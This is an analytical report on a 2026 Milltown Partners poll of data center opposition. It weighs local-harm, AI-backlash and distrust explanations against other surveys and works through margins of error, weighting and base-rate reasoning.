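# The Milltown Partners poll on data center opposition, and what other evidence says about who opposes data centers and why

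## Background: the data center dispute and how to read a poll about it

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Companies have run data centers for decades, but artificial intelligence (AI) has set off a wave of construction in the United States, and many people who live near proposed sites object. By mid-2026 their objections had reached state legislatures and Congress. That June, Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI labs, published a poll on data center opposition, and several news outlets concluded from it that opponents are mainly protesting against AI. To weigh that explanation against others, readers need to know how data centers affect the people around them and what a poll can measure.

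### The buildings and the money

Anyone who opens a website or sends an email uses a data center. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, explains that these buildings hold rows of racked servers, cooling systems that remove the servers' heat around the clock, and backup generators for power cuts. Ordinary web traffic runs on general-purpose processors, but generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, relies on graphics processing units (GPUs), which are suited to the heavy mathematics involved. An AI company needs large numbers of GPUs both to train a model on huge amounts of data and to run it for millions of users.

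That demand favors very large sites. The industry calls a data center "hyperscale" when it has at least 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet of floor space. Google built the first in The Dalles, Oregon, in 2006. A 100-megawatt site uses about as much electricity in a year as 81,000 American homes. Many data centers are much smaller, and some hold ten racks or fewer. There is also no agreed standard for what to count. Darbro, in an article published by the University of Chicago, gives 3,000 operating US data centers as of January 2026, while Scott gives more than 5,400 for 2025. The number of Americans who live "near a data center" therefore depends partly on which list one uses.

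Five companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. The total includes chips and other equipment as well as buildings. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, $88 billion. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta will together spend nearly three times what they spent two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*.

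### What residents gain and lose

Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, and much of the best evidence on local effects comes from there. The main official review is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates policy for the state legislature. Industry representatives told JLARC staff that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people once it is running, half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months and may employ 1,500 workers on site at its peak. Across Virginia, the industry supports about 74,000 jobs, some 59,000 of them in construction, according to the breakdown in GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a brief from a research center at George Mason University. Residents who are told that a project will bring more than a thousand jobs may therefore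 feel misled a few years later, even if the claim was true, because most of those jobs end when construction does.

Tax revenue is the better argument for data centers, at least for a county. In five Virginia localities with established data center markets, the industry supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. The state, however, gave up $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year through a sales tax exemption for data centers, and GMU CARE estimates that it gets back about 48 cents in other state revenue for each dollar exempted.

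Electricity bills are the most disputed item. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers modestly lowered average US retail rates between 2015 and 2024, with residential prices falling about 0.4% for every 10% increase in data center capacity. The reasoning is that a big new customer takes on a share of the grid's large fixed costs, so the average rate falls if serving that customer costs less per unit than the existing average. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund. To isolate data center growth that was unrelated to power prices, their causal estimate relies on an unusual instrument, the length of highway planned for each state in 1947. This instrument is statistically rather weak, though their significance test allows for that.

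The result concerns a period when most of the grid had spare capacity, and the three authors warn that supply limits could reverse it. Something like that seems to have happened on PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and several other eastern and midwestern states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when needed. The trade publication Utility Dive (2026) reported that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the payments from the last four auctions to existing and forecast data center demand. That figure doesn't measure how much of the cost has reached households. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet" for that state, which is also on PJM.

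Forecasts are more pessimistic. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled 371 announced projects in Texas and found that they would add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to residential costs in one representative case, or about $15 a month for a household with average US consumption. JLARC found that Virginia's data centers were paying their full cost of service in 2024, but expected their growth to cost a typical customer of Dominion Energy, a major Virginia utility, an extra $14 to $37 a month by 2040. It is therefore fairly reasonable to expect higher bills on a crowded grid, although that expectation does not fit the past decade well. People who live far from a data center can also have this worry, because a household can help pay for one that is hundreds of miles away.

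The burdens of water use, noise and land use fall mostly on neighbors. Most of Virginia's data centers use no more water than a large office building, but a hyperscale site can use an estimated 5 million gallons a day. Scott describes a Meta data center in Newton County, Georgia, that uses 10% of the county's water. A family living 1,000 feet from it lost water pressure and suspects the construction filled their well with sediment.

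The noise is a constant low-frequency hum. JLARC found that it is too quiet to damage hearing and rarely loud enough to break local noise ordinances, which officials typically write to address noise such as parties and barking dogs. Most data centers draw no noise complaints, but the hum from others can be miserable to live near. One northern Virginia resident, who lives within a mile of 14 data centers, said she could feel it behind her eyes. About a third of the state's data centers are near residential areas, in some cases because zoning codes did not treat them as industrial buildings.

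### From zoning meetings to Congress

The fights started over particular sites. By around the time of JLARC's review, organized opponents in Virginia had stalled projects and decided elections, according to Bisnow, a real estate news outlet. In Indiana, Google dropped a plan for Indianapolis after a local backlash, and residents of the small city of Hobart organized against two more projects. Inside Climate News' *A New Unifying Issue* noted that opponents there talked much more about electricity bills than about climate change. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash*, from early 2026, traced the conflicts mainly to energy and water.

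Even then, some of the opposition was in places without a data center. Johnson County, Iowa, adopted a one-year moratorium (a temporary ban on new data centers) in 2025 to give itself time to write rules, although a county supervisor told Heatmap that developers had shown hardly any interest in the county. Developers were meanwhile moving into new areas. By Darbro's figures, 39% of planned data centers are in areas that have none.

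National politicians took sides early in the boom. President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centers. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a nonbinding pledge at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide halt on construction to press for AI regulation. The halt would last "until legislation is enacted that safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence."

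By June, party was no longer a good guide to where people stood on data centers. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, was urging his legislature to regulate the industry, and New York's Democratic legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on large projects. In *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, Teirstein and Yoder counted more than 800 groups opposing planned data centers across 49 states.

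### Three explanations, and what each predicts

The most familiar account, the local-harm explanation, is that people oppose data centers because of what they expect the buildings to do to their bills, water, quiet and land. It often comes with the label "not in my backyard," or NIMBY, for people who accept that something should exist but do not want it near their own homes. The label does not fit someone who wants no data centers anywhere. The term is usually an insult, but it can apply whether or not the objection is sound, and a person may simply be attached to a place. Megan Mullin, a public policy professor at UCLA, spoke in The Week's *The data center backlash* of Americans' "deep affinity for where we live."

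If local harm is the main reason people oppose data centers, opposition should be strongest among people who live near one or expect to, and people should object more to a nearby data center than to data centers in general. Credible protection against higher bills or noise should also win over some opponents. But people usually fight a project before it is built, so the relevant neighbors may live near a proposed site. And because electricity costs are spread across a whole grid, people can expect higher bills without living near a data center.

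The AI explanation doesn't depend on where people live. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, says in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026), "What they oppose is AI." On this view, the data center is the one part of the AI industry that an ordinary person can find on a map and bring up at a county meeting. Opposition should then follow people's opinions of AI, including fears for their jobs or for humanity's survival, and should be about as common far from data centers as near them. An equally large and noisy warehouse should provoke less anger, and quieter fans and recycled cooling water should change few minds.

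Distrust is harder to separate out. A person may like AI, use it at work, and still believe that its owners will keep the profits and leave the town with the costs. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that technology executives are "real, actual villains to a lot of people." Governments also give people reasons to be suspicious. Scott cites a finding by Good Jobs First, a group that campaigns for openness about subsidies, that 36 states subsidize data centers and only 11 of them disclose which companies benefit. If distrust drives opposition, people with less confidence in large companies and officials should be more opposed, and an enforceable rule should reassure people more than a voluntary pledge.

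These explanations can all be true of the same person. Somebody who distrusts a company will also doubt its promise to cover the cost of its power, and will then expect a higher bill, which looks like local harm in a survey. Comparing people who live near data centers with people who live far away only partly separates the explanations. If both groups oppose data centers equally often, that counts against a simple "not in my backyard" explanation, but it is consistent with concern about AI, distrust of companies, or worry about regional electricity prices.

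### Reading the polls

In a poll, opponents are the respondents who say they oppose data centers, so their number depends on the question and on who is asked. The same person could answer no to "Do you oppose data centers?" and yes to "Would you oppose one in your area?" A poll of registered voters leaves out, for instance, a noncitizen who rents a flat next door to a data center, but a poll of all adults can include that person.

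Pollsters also find respondents in different ways. Some use an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, perhaps through a rewards website. Others recruit at random, for example by mailing invitations to addresses drawn from a list of nearly every home in the country. Random recruitment gives almost everyone a known chance of selection. A pollster who uses an opt-in panel has to assume that people who join panels resemble people who don't, once the results are adjusted for traits such as age and education.

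That adjustment is called weighting. It also lets pollsters oversample, or boost, a group, which means interviewing more of its members than its share of the population would justify. A national poll of 1,000 people would include about 25 Virginians, too few to estimate opinion in Virginia with much precision. A pollster could instead interview 500 Virginians and count each as a twentieth of a person in the national total.

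The margin of error measures how far a poll result may differ from the true share because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, it is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. In about 95 samples out of 100, the true share lies within that distance of the result. If half of 1,000 respondents give an answer, the margin is about 3 percentage points either way. If half of a subgroup of 100 give it, the margin is nearly 10 points. Weighting usually widens the margin, which does not include errors caused by badly worded questions or an unrepresentative panel.

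The share of *opponents who live near* a data center differs from the share of *people living near one who oppose* it. In a hypothetical county of 1,000 people, 100 live near a data center. Of those 100, 80 oppose it, as do 450 of the other 900. Opposition is more common among the neighbors, at 80% against 50%. But only 80 of the county's 530 opponents, or 15%, live nearby, because few people of any opinion do. The useful comparison for that 15% is the base rate, the 10% of all residents who live nearby. If living nearby made no difference to people's views, about 10% of opponents would live nearby too.

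## The Milltown Partners poll: design, findings and reporting

Milltown Partners published the poll on June 22, 2026, in *Behind the Backlash* (2026), a report on who opposes data centers and what might change their minds. Readers must fill in a contact form to get the full report, and the public page has no questionnaire or tables. The publicly available numbers come from news stories and from StrategyCorp's *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026), a summary for Canadian developers. These accounts mostly agree, but they differ on the most quoted result, the 8%.

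### The firm and its interest in the subject

Milltown advises companies, investors, sports franchises and well-known individuals on their reputations and on public policy. It has more than 180 staff in six cities and belongs to an employee trust, according to a directory of public affairs firms, Best in Brussels' *Milltown Partners* (2026). The first news story on the poll, Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, says Milltown "counsels leading AI labs and tech startups." A job advertisement, Milltown Partners' *Communications Specialist*, also lists AI labs among the clients a recruit would advise, but neither source names a lab. The directory lists CoreWeave as a key client of the Brussels office. CoreWeave rents out computing power from AI data centers, so it has an obvious stake in the poll's subject.

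On its website, Milltown Partners offers to refine clients' messages and protect their "licence to operate," roughly the public and political consent a company needs to do business. The directory entry lists polls and focus groups as research that supports "message development and advocacy." *Behind the Backlash* looks like the same kind of work, though it names no client as its sponsor. Milltown starts from the industry's problem, billions of dollars of blocked or stalled projects, and promises readers "the messages most likely to move public opinion." The report is probably also an advertisement, since anyone who fills in the form tells Milltown that they are interested in data center opposition.

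None of this means Milltown made up its numbers. A flattering poll would serve a client badly if it was about to spend millions on a campaign. Some of the results are also bad news for the industry. Three times as many voters support a construction ban as oppose one, and an AI lab is unlikely to welcome the finding that its product is the problem.

A pollster's interests have more room to affect the wording of questions, the choice of results to release and, above all, the interpretation. If opponents mainly object to AI and to large companies, the remedy is a national communications campaign, which Milltown sells. Objections mainly to noise and bills would instead call for better engineering and a fairer contract with the utility. StrategyCorp, another communications firm, draws the first conclusion and tells developers that a program aimed only at immediate neighbors is unlikely to work.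 That conclusion could still be right, but it needs more checking than the percentages do, and outsiders cannot check much of it without the questionnaire.

### The sample and its margin of error

Milltown surveyed 6,872 registered voters through online panels between May 10 and May 20, 2026. These were probably opt-in panels, the usual source for a sample of this size. Reporters have sometimes generalized from registered voters to Americans. Bove, in Fortune, refers to "Americans" who oppose data centers, and Axios' *Seattle data center ban mirrors wider AI backlash* (2026) describes the sample as nearly 7,000 Americans.

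Milltown Partners oversampled Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina. Axios describes these as states with current data center projects, and Milltown Partners adds that "key elections are being fought" there. Virginia, which has many data centers, was not oversampled. Axios mentions the oversampling but not the weights that should correct for it. Without those weights, the national figures would lean toward places where companies are already building.

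The stated margin of error is 3 percentage points, which is oddly wide. For a simple random sample of 6,872 people who split evenly on a question, the formula gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 6,872) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points. Run backward, the same formula shows that a 3-point margin belongs to a sample of 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,070 people. By its own stated precision, then, the poll is worth about 1,070 random interviews, less than a sixth of the number Milltown conducted.

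Polls normally lose some effective sample size, which is the number of interviews in a simple random sample that would give the same precision. Pollsters call the ratio of interviews conducted to effective sample size the design effect. The loss usually comes from weighting, because when a few respondents have large weights, the result depends heavily on who they happen to be. A common approximation for the design effect is 1 + (s/m)², where m is the average weight and s is the standard deviation of the weights.

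YouGov polled 2,247 registered voters for Caltech in December 2025. The weights averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the formula gives a design effect of about 1.25, which widens the simple margin of error from 2.07 points to 2.3, the figure Caltech reports. The design effect is 1.68 in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults from a randomly recruited panel, and would be about 6.4 for the Milltown poll.

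Heavy oversampling of the five states could explain part of this. If Milltown interviewed 1,000 voters in each of those states, which hold about 30% of the US population, and the other 1,872 elsewhere, weighting the states back to their true size would produce a design effect of about 2 and a margin of about 1.7 points. Ordinary weighting for age or education would add a little more. The 3-point margin may also apply to separate samples rather than the whole poll. If Milltown drew one national sample and five state samples, all of equal size, each would have about 1,145 people and a margin of 2.9 points. Or the 3 points may just be a cautious round number. Milltown's public page does not include enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

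### What voters answered

In the poll, 38% of voters said they would support a data center near their home, 34% said they would oppose it, and 28% took neither side. If the poll's effective sample size is 1,070, the margin of error on the gap between supporters and opponents is about 5 points, so the 4-point lead for supporters could easily be chance. If it were the full 6,872 interviews, the margin would be 2 points and supporters would be clearly ahead. It is safer to describe the result as an even split between supporters, opponents and the undecided, as the trade publication Redmond Channel Partner does in *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects*. Gallup asked a different question and found far more opposition.

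In the same poll, 49% of voters supported a moratorium on building new data centers, 16% opposed one, 27% neither supported nor opposed it, and 8% did not know. Since 34% opposed a data center near home, at least 15% of voters must support a moratorium without opposing a data center near home. Axios infers that many voters are wary of the pace and terms of construction rather than against data centers as such. That inference seems fair, though voters did not tell Milltown this themselves.

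Energy bills were the most common complaint, at 67%, followed by the belief that the gains will go mainly to companies (59%), water use (57%), house prices (55%), noise (36%) and the look of the buildings (24%). These six percentages add up to 298, so respondents could give more than one answer, and on average they gave about three. Bove adds that about half worry about the local environment.

The sources differ on whose complaints these are. Bove reports the 67% and the 59% as shares of voters, while StrategyCorp attributes the same numbers to opponents. If 67% of all voters expect data centers to raise energy bills, some supporters must share the worry, because opponents and undecided voters together make up only 62% of the sample. But if the figure is 67% of opponents, the opponents who expect higher bills are only about 23% of voters.

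None of the six complaints is about AI itself. Five are about the household or the neighborhood, and the sixth, the belief that companies will keep the gains, fits the distrust explanation. Milltown may also have asked about jobs or AI safety, but neither appears in the ranking that StrategyCorp gives. From these answers alone, a reader would probably conclude that people are worried about money and water.

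### Pledges and messages

Much of the survey was about what might persuade voters to support data centers. The most effective message, according to StrategyCorp, was that data centers can save families money through local taxes, commitments to hold down utility costs and investment in energy infrastructure. It raised support by 11.4 points, more than messages about the benefits of AI, the local economy or international competition.

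That is a large gain, but its meaning depends on how Milltown measured it. The best method would be to show the message to a random half of the voters and compare their answers with the other half's. If Milltown asked the same people before and after they read the message, some may have guessed the answer Milltown wanted and given it. The gain might also be smaller in a real dispute, where opponents can reply.

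Milltown tested specific pledges and claims too, some of them about water:

| Pledge or claim | Share of voters it convinced |
|---|---|
| Cool the site with reclaimed wastewater | 64% |
| Recycle the same cooling water in a closed loop | 61% |
| Pay 100% of the project's energy and infrastructure costs | 60% |
| Reduce power draw at peak times | 56% |
| Invest in local roads, water systems and infrastructure | 54% |
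| Cover any increase in household electricity bills | 49% |
| Fund local schools, food banks and libraries | 49% |
| Offer free training and apprenticeships | 48% |
| Water use is less than 1% of what irrigated corn takes | 45% |
| Water use is less than half that of a golf course | 44% |
| Water use is 0.2% of freshwater use | 43% |
| Buy renewable energy to match the electricity used | 41% |
| Water use is a fraction of one farm's on a hot afternoon | 40% |
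| An hour of PlayStation compared with 200 AI prompts | 27% |

Voters preferred a change in how the data center works to a comparison that makes its water use look small. StrategyCorp says voters see these comparisons as deflection, which is plausible, but the percentages do not show why voters were unpersuaded. A promise to cover any increase in household bills did worse than a promise to pay the project's own costs, which is odd because the first protects families more directly. Perhaps voters heard it as an admission that bills will rise.

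Milltown asked voters which argument about AI itself was the most convincing and which was the least. The claim that AI helps doctors find cancers months earlier and design better treatments ranked first, with 46% choosing it as the most convincing and 7% as the least. Faster scientific work came second, with 24% choosing it as the most convincing. Only 11% chose economic growth as the most convincing, and 24% chose it as the least. These figures are not comparable with those in the table, because choosing from a list is a different task from judging whether a single claim is convincing.

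The water results are some evidence against the AI explanation, because the two cooling pledges convinced the most voters. But the figures cover all voters, and many of those convinced may already have supported data centers. StrategyCorp does not give the share of opponents who found each pledge convincing, which would be more useful.

### AI, Big Tech and proximity

The Milltown Partners report concludes that opposition is "not primarily driven by proximity" but by wider concerns about AI, Big Tech and economic fairness. This conclusion is based on the finding that voters' views of AI and the largest technology companies were a "stronger indicator" of opposition than living close to a data center, according to Redmond Channel Partner, which gives no figures for either.

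A "stronger indicator" could mean several things, some of which reveal little about how neighbors react. Suppose 8 in 100 voters know of a data center nearby, and this makes each of them 30 percentage points more likely to oppose data centers, adding 2.4 opponents per 100 voters. Suppose also that half of all voters distrust AI, and this makes each of them only 20 points more likely to be opponents, adding 10 per 100 voters. Distrust of AI would then predict opposition better across the whole country, even though knowing of a nearby data center had a larger effect on each person. Milltown may have compared the sizes of the two effects directly, in which case this objection doesn't apply.

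A correlation also doesn't show which attitude came first. A voter whose town is fighting a Meta project could easily come to dislike Meta because of the fight.

Even if the result is sound, it does not separate concern about AI from other concerns. Milltown's conclusion groups AI with Big Tech and fairness, which fit the distrust explanation at least as well. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but resents the company that owns it would count toward that conclusion, as would someone who fears AI. Distinguishing between them would require separate results for AI and for technology companies.

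### How the findings traveled

Axios took the findings as a sign that data centers are now "a stand-in for broader anger at an AI future." That phrase is Axios's own. The closest line that Redmond Channel Partner quotes from the report is a much weaker claim, that "the backlash against data centers is about more than data centers."

Axios later reused the phrase. In a local story about New Orleans, it presented the stand-in interpretation as true "according to new polling" and left out the 8% figure. In its July 23 Seattle story, Axios stated that interpretation as fact before giving the poll's numbers.

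Articles about the poll also place interview comments close to its findings. Tom Brookes, a researcher at Milltown, told Axios that AI is arriving when Americans "already feel angry, insecure and pessimistic." Vila's remark that data center opponents really oppose AI also came from an interview, and he works for Data Center Watch, not Milltown. In Bove's article, the remark comes soon after the 8% figure, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a poll result.

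### Three versions of the 8%

The body of the first Axios story has the most careful version of the finding, which is that 8% of respondents who oppose data centers say they know of one or more near their home. But the story opens by claiming that only a small fraction of opponents "actually live near one." That is a different claim, because people can live near a data center without knowing it. Fortune's headline on Bove's article and StrategyCorp also replace knowing of a data center nearby with living near one.

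Bove later gives a different figure, writing that 23% of Americans think a data center might be near their home, including 8% who know for sure. The 8% is now a share of all Americans.

Both figures could be correct. If 8% of all voters and 8% of opponents know of a data center nearby, opponents are as likely as other voters to know of one. A reporter may instead have attached a single number to the wrong group.

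StrategyCorp makes the coincidence harder to believe. In its summary, supporters are almost four times more likely than opponents to have a data center in their community, which implies a figure of about 30% for supporters. With 38% of voters in support and 34% opposed, those two groups alone would contribute

0.38 × 30% + 0.34 × 8% ≈ 14%

of all voters, well above 8% before anyone counts the undecided. The three statements therefore cannot all describe answers to one question. Perhaps the figure for supporters includes people who only think that there may be a data center nearby, as Bove's 23% does. Or perhaps the 8% of Americans is a mistake.

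It is also unclear who counts as an opponent. Opponents may be the 34% who would oppose a data center near their home, or people who answered a more general question negatively. If they are about a third of an effective sample of 1,070, the margin of error on the 8% is nearly 3 points either way. Until Milltown releases the question and the table, the version in the body of the Axios story is the best one to use, because it specifies both the group and what its members said they knew.

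## What the 8% figure shows, and what maps add

In the Milltown Partners poll, 8% of the voters who oppose data centers said they know of one or more near their home. Axios concluded that most opposition "isn't coming from neighbors," which is probably true. But the 8% figure doesn't show that proximity has little to do with whether a person opposes data centers. Testing that requires knowing what share of people who live near data centers oppose them.

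### The missing base rate

Bayes' rule converts one share into the other. Let O stand for opposing a data center near home and K for knowing of one there. Then

P(O | K) = P(K | O) × P(O) / P(K).

Here P(O | K) is the share of opponents among voters who know of a data center nearby, and P(K | O) is the share of opponents who know of one, which is the poll's 8%. P(O) is the share of all voters who are opponents. P(K) is the base rate, the share of all voters who know of a data center nearby. If the opponents are the 34% of voters who would oppose a data center near their home, the rule becomes

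P(O | K) = 0.08 × 0.34 / P(K) = 0.0272 / P(K).

In a group of 1,000 voters, that means 340 opponents, about 27 of whom know of a data center near home. Whether 27 is a lot depends on how many of all 1,000 voters know of one nearby. The base rates in this table are illustrations, not poll results.

| Voters who know of a data center nearby | Opposition among those voters | Opposition among all other voters |
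|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 33% |
| 8% | 34% | 34% |
| 12% | 23% | 36% |

The 8% in the headlines is compatible with every row. If the base rate is 5%, voters who know of a data center nearby are much more likely than others to oppose data centers, and the local-harm explanation looks strong. If it is 12%, they are less likely to oppose them, perhaps because living near a data center turns out to be better than people expect.

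Milltown could settle the matter by publishing either the share of all voters who know of a data center near their home or the share of those voters who oppose data centers.

The published accounts conflict, but either would support Milltown's conclusion better than the 8% of opponents alone does. If Bove is right that 8% of all Americans know of a data center nearby, those people are no more opposed than anyone else. If StrategyCorp is right that far more supporters than opponents have one in their community, then at least 14% of all voters have one nearby, and at most 19% of those voters are opponents. But the 8% figure for opponents has a sampling error of about 3 points, so even if exactly 8% of all voters know of a data center nearby, opposition among them could be anywhere from 21% to 47%.

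The claim that most opponents are not neighbors could hardly have been false. If 8% of voters know of a data center nearby and all of them oppose it, they would still be only 8/34, or 24%, of all opponents. Who the opponents are still matters to anyone counting votes for a national moratorium.

### Knowing of a data center and living near one

Far more people live near a data center than know of one. The best estimate comes from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (2026). Using locations from Data Center Map, an industry database, as of February 19, 2026, Pew found that 38% of Americans live within 5 miles of an operating data center. Another 4% live within 5 miles of only a planned one, for a total of 42%. "Planned" includes sites under construction and land that developers are holding for later.

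Bove's article reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data center, and also cites Pew's figure that 38% of people live within 5 miles of one. If "near" meant within 5 miles in both, 2.72% of people would live near a data center and oppose one near home. By Bayes' rule, opposition would then be 7% (0.0272 / 0.38) among people within 5 miles and 50% among everyone else. Pew compared the views of the two groups and found nothing close to that gap. It is much more likely that most people within 5 miles of a data center don't know about it or don't count it as near.

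*Data Center Survey Analysis* (2026), by the public affairs and polling firm Global Strategy Group, measured this ignorance more directly. Its respondents included 1,351 registered voters in counties that already have a data center. When asked where the closest one was, 15% of these voters said it was in their community or immediate area, 30% said elsewhere in their county, 25% said outside the county, and 29% did not know enough to say. More than half therefore did not know that their own county had one. Among all voters, 16% placed the closest data center in their community, so having one in the county did not make people more likely to think one was nearby.

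This isn't very surprising. A data center can look like a warehouse from the road, and a resident may have no reason to ask what is inside. A circle with a five-mile radius is also large, covering 79 square miles, which is more than the District of Columbia. Someone who lives 4 miles from a data center will probably never hear it and could reasonably tell a pollster that there isn't one near home.

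The base rate also depends heavily on how the question is worded. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, a memo from the climate advocacy group Climate Power, describes a separate poll in which 45% of voters had heard about data center construction in their communities.

| Measure of proximity | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Know for sure of a data center near home | 8% of Americans | Bove |
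| Think the closest one is in their community or immediate area | 16% of voters | Global Strategy Group |
| Think developers are planning or considering one there | 20% of voters | Global Strategy Group |
| Live within 5 miles of an operating one | 38% of Americans | Pew Research Center |
| Live within 5 miles of an operating or planned one | 42% of Americans | Pew Research Center |
| Have heard about construction in their communities | 45% of voters | Climate Power |

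The largest of these shares is more than five times the smallest. Anyone who argues that opponents rarely live near a data center therefore needs to use the same measure for opponents and everyone else.

### Do people near a data center think differently?

Pew Research Center used one measure for everyone when it surveyed 8,512 US adults from its randomly recruited panel between January 20 and 26, 2026. It published the comparison by distance in April, the month Axios gives for the poll. People who live near an operating or planned data center were about as likely as others to have heard of data centers, and they had similar views of how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs.

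This result counts against a simple "not in my backyard" explanation. It is better evidence than the 8% figure because respondents didn't have to know where the data centers were. Its main limitation is that it concerns beliefs about impacts.

The published questions in Pew Research Center's *Wave 185* (2026) cover whether people think data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for local jobs, home energy costs, the environment, the quality of life of people nearby, and local tax revenue, but not whether they support or oppose a data center. Someone who thinks data centers are bad for people nearby may have no reason to fight one unless it is near their own home. Pew put the five questions to the 6,715 people who had heard at least a little about data centers, after defining them as buildings that power streaming, AI, online banking and other things. Under that definition, someone who lives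 near either a bank's servers or an AI campus counts as living near a data center.

The 5-mile cutoff also groups together people in very different situations. Most operating data centers are in urban areas, and many of the people near one live in a city with a small facility that bothers nobody. People who live near a planned site but not an operating one are among the most likely to be in a dispute, but they make up only 4 of the 42 percentage points, or about a tenth of the group. If they were 30 points more likely than everyone else to think data centers harmful, and the rest of the group held average views, the whole group would be about 3 points more negative than people farther away. That is roughly the smallest gap that a survey of this size can distinguish from chance. Pew's article calls the two groups' views similar without giving percentages, so a gap of 2 or 3 points would fit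 its description.

Differences between city and country residents could also hide an effect of distance, but adjusting for party does not help the local-harm explanation. City residents are more likely to be Democrats, and Democrats in the same survey had a worse opinion of data centers. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of Democrats called data centers mostly bad for the environment, compared with 31% of Republicans. If the people near data centers were 10 points more Democratic than the people far away, party alone would make them about 2 points more negative. So if the two groups' raw views are the same, living near a data center goes with slightly less worry once party is taken into account.

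People's views were much more closely related to how much they had heard about data centers. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. For quality of life nearby, the figures were 51% and 35%. Gramlich and colleagues' figures suggest that people form their opinions of data centers mainly from news and conversation, but they don't prove that the news changed anyone's mind, because people who already dislike data centers may pay more attention to news about them.

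### Old sites in cities, new sites in the country

Most of the people Pew Research Center classifies as living near a data center live near existing ones, and developers are now building in different places. The counts below use the regional totals in Pew's article, split by its urban and rural percentages.

| Data centers | Total | Urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 3,068 | 87% (about 2,670) | 13% (about 400) |
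| Planned | 1,556 | 33% (about 510) | 67% (about 1,040) |

If developers finished every project on the list, the number of data centers would rise by about a fifth in urban areas and more than triple in rural ones. Three-quarters of the planned sites are in the South and Midwest.

Even so, the planned sites would bring only another 4% of Americans within 5 miles of a data center, because few people live around the rural sites and developers often build near existing data centers. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that 89% of existing data centers have another within 5 miles. Still, 4% of the country is about 14 million people, who could fill many county meetings without changing a national average much.

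Rural opinion has also changed since January. When Pew repeated its questions between July 20 and August 9, the share of rural residents who called data centers bad for the environment had risen from 32% to 50% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). The national share rose from 39% to 54% (Kennedy, 2026, *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*), so the gap between rural residents and the country as a whole narrowed from seven points to four. The near-and-far comparison predates this shift and would be worth repeating.

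Local officials in Michigan believe opposition is stronger outside the cities. CLOSUP, a policy research center at the University of Michigan, asked them how most of their residents would react to a large data center in or near their community. In CLOSUP's *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, 62% of township officials chose "strongly oppose," compared with 35% of city officials. Townships cover most of rural Michigan, though some are suburbs. The answers are guesses about their residents' opinions, and officials probably hear most from residents angry enough to attend a meeting.

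### Counties where people are fighting a project

The Global Strategy Group survey is more useful here because it deliberately included places with disputes. The firm interviewed 2,070 registered voters through a web panel from April 9 to 19, 2026. A national sample made up 1,003 of these interviews, and the rest were extra interviews with particular groups. The firm used Heatmap's data to identify counties with existing, upcoming and contested data centers. It classed a county as contested if a data center there had been canceled, the local government had stopped or restricted data centers, or Heatmap had observed opposition. A county could belong to more than one category.

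Climate Power and America Is All In, which both campaign for climate action, each received a memo on the results. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) and *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) give the same dates, sample and numbers, so they count as one survey. The clients want to promote wind and solar power, so they have a stake in the questions about clean energy but little stake in the comparison between counties.

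| Registered voters | Oppose data centers in the US | Oppose one in their community | Support one in their community | Have heard some or a lot about local plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34% | 44% | 35% | 35% |
| In counties with an existing data center | 35% | 45% | 36% | 38% |
| In counties with an upcoming one | 35% | 46% | 37% | 43% |
| In contested counties, urban or suburban | 36% | 45% | 37% | 46% |
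| In contested counties, rural | 45% | 55% | 26% | 54% |

Voters in counties with an existing or upcoming data center differed little from voters in general, which is consistent with Pew's findings. But rural voters in contested counties were 11 points more likely than all voters to oppose a data center in their community. The margin of error is 5.9 points for this group of 272 people and about 7 points for the gap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

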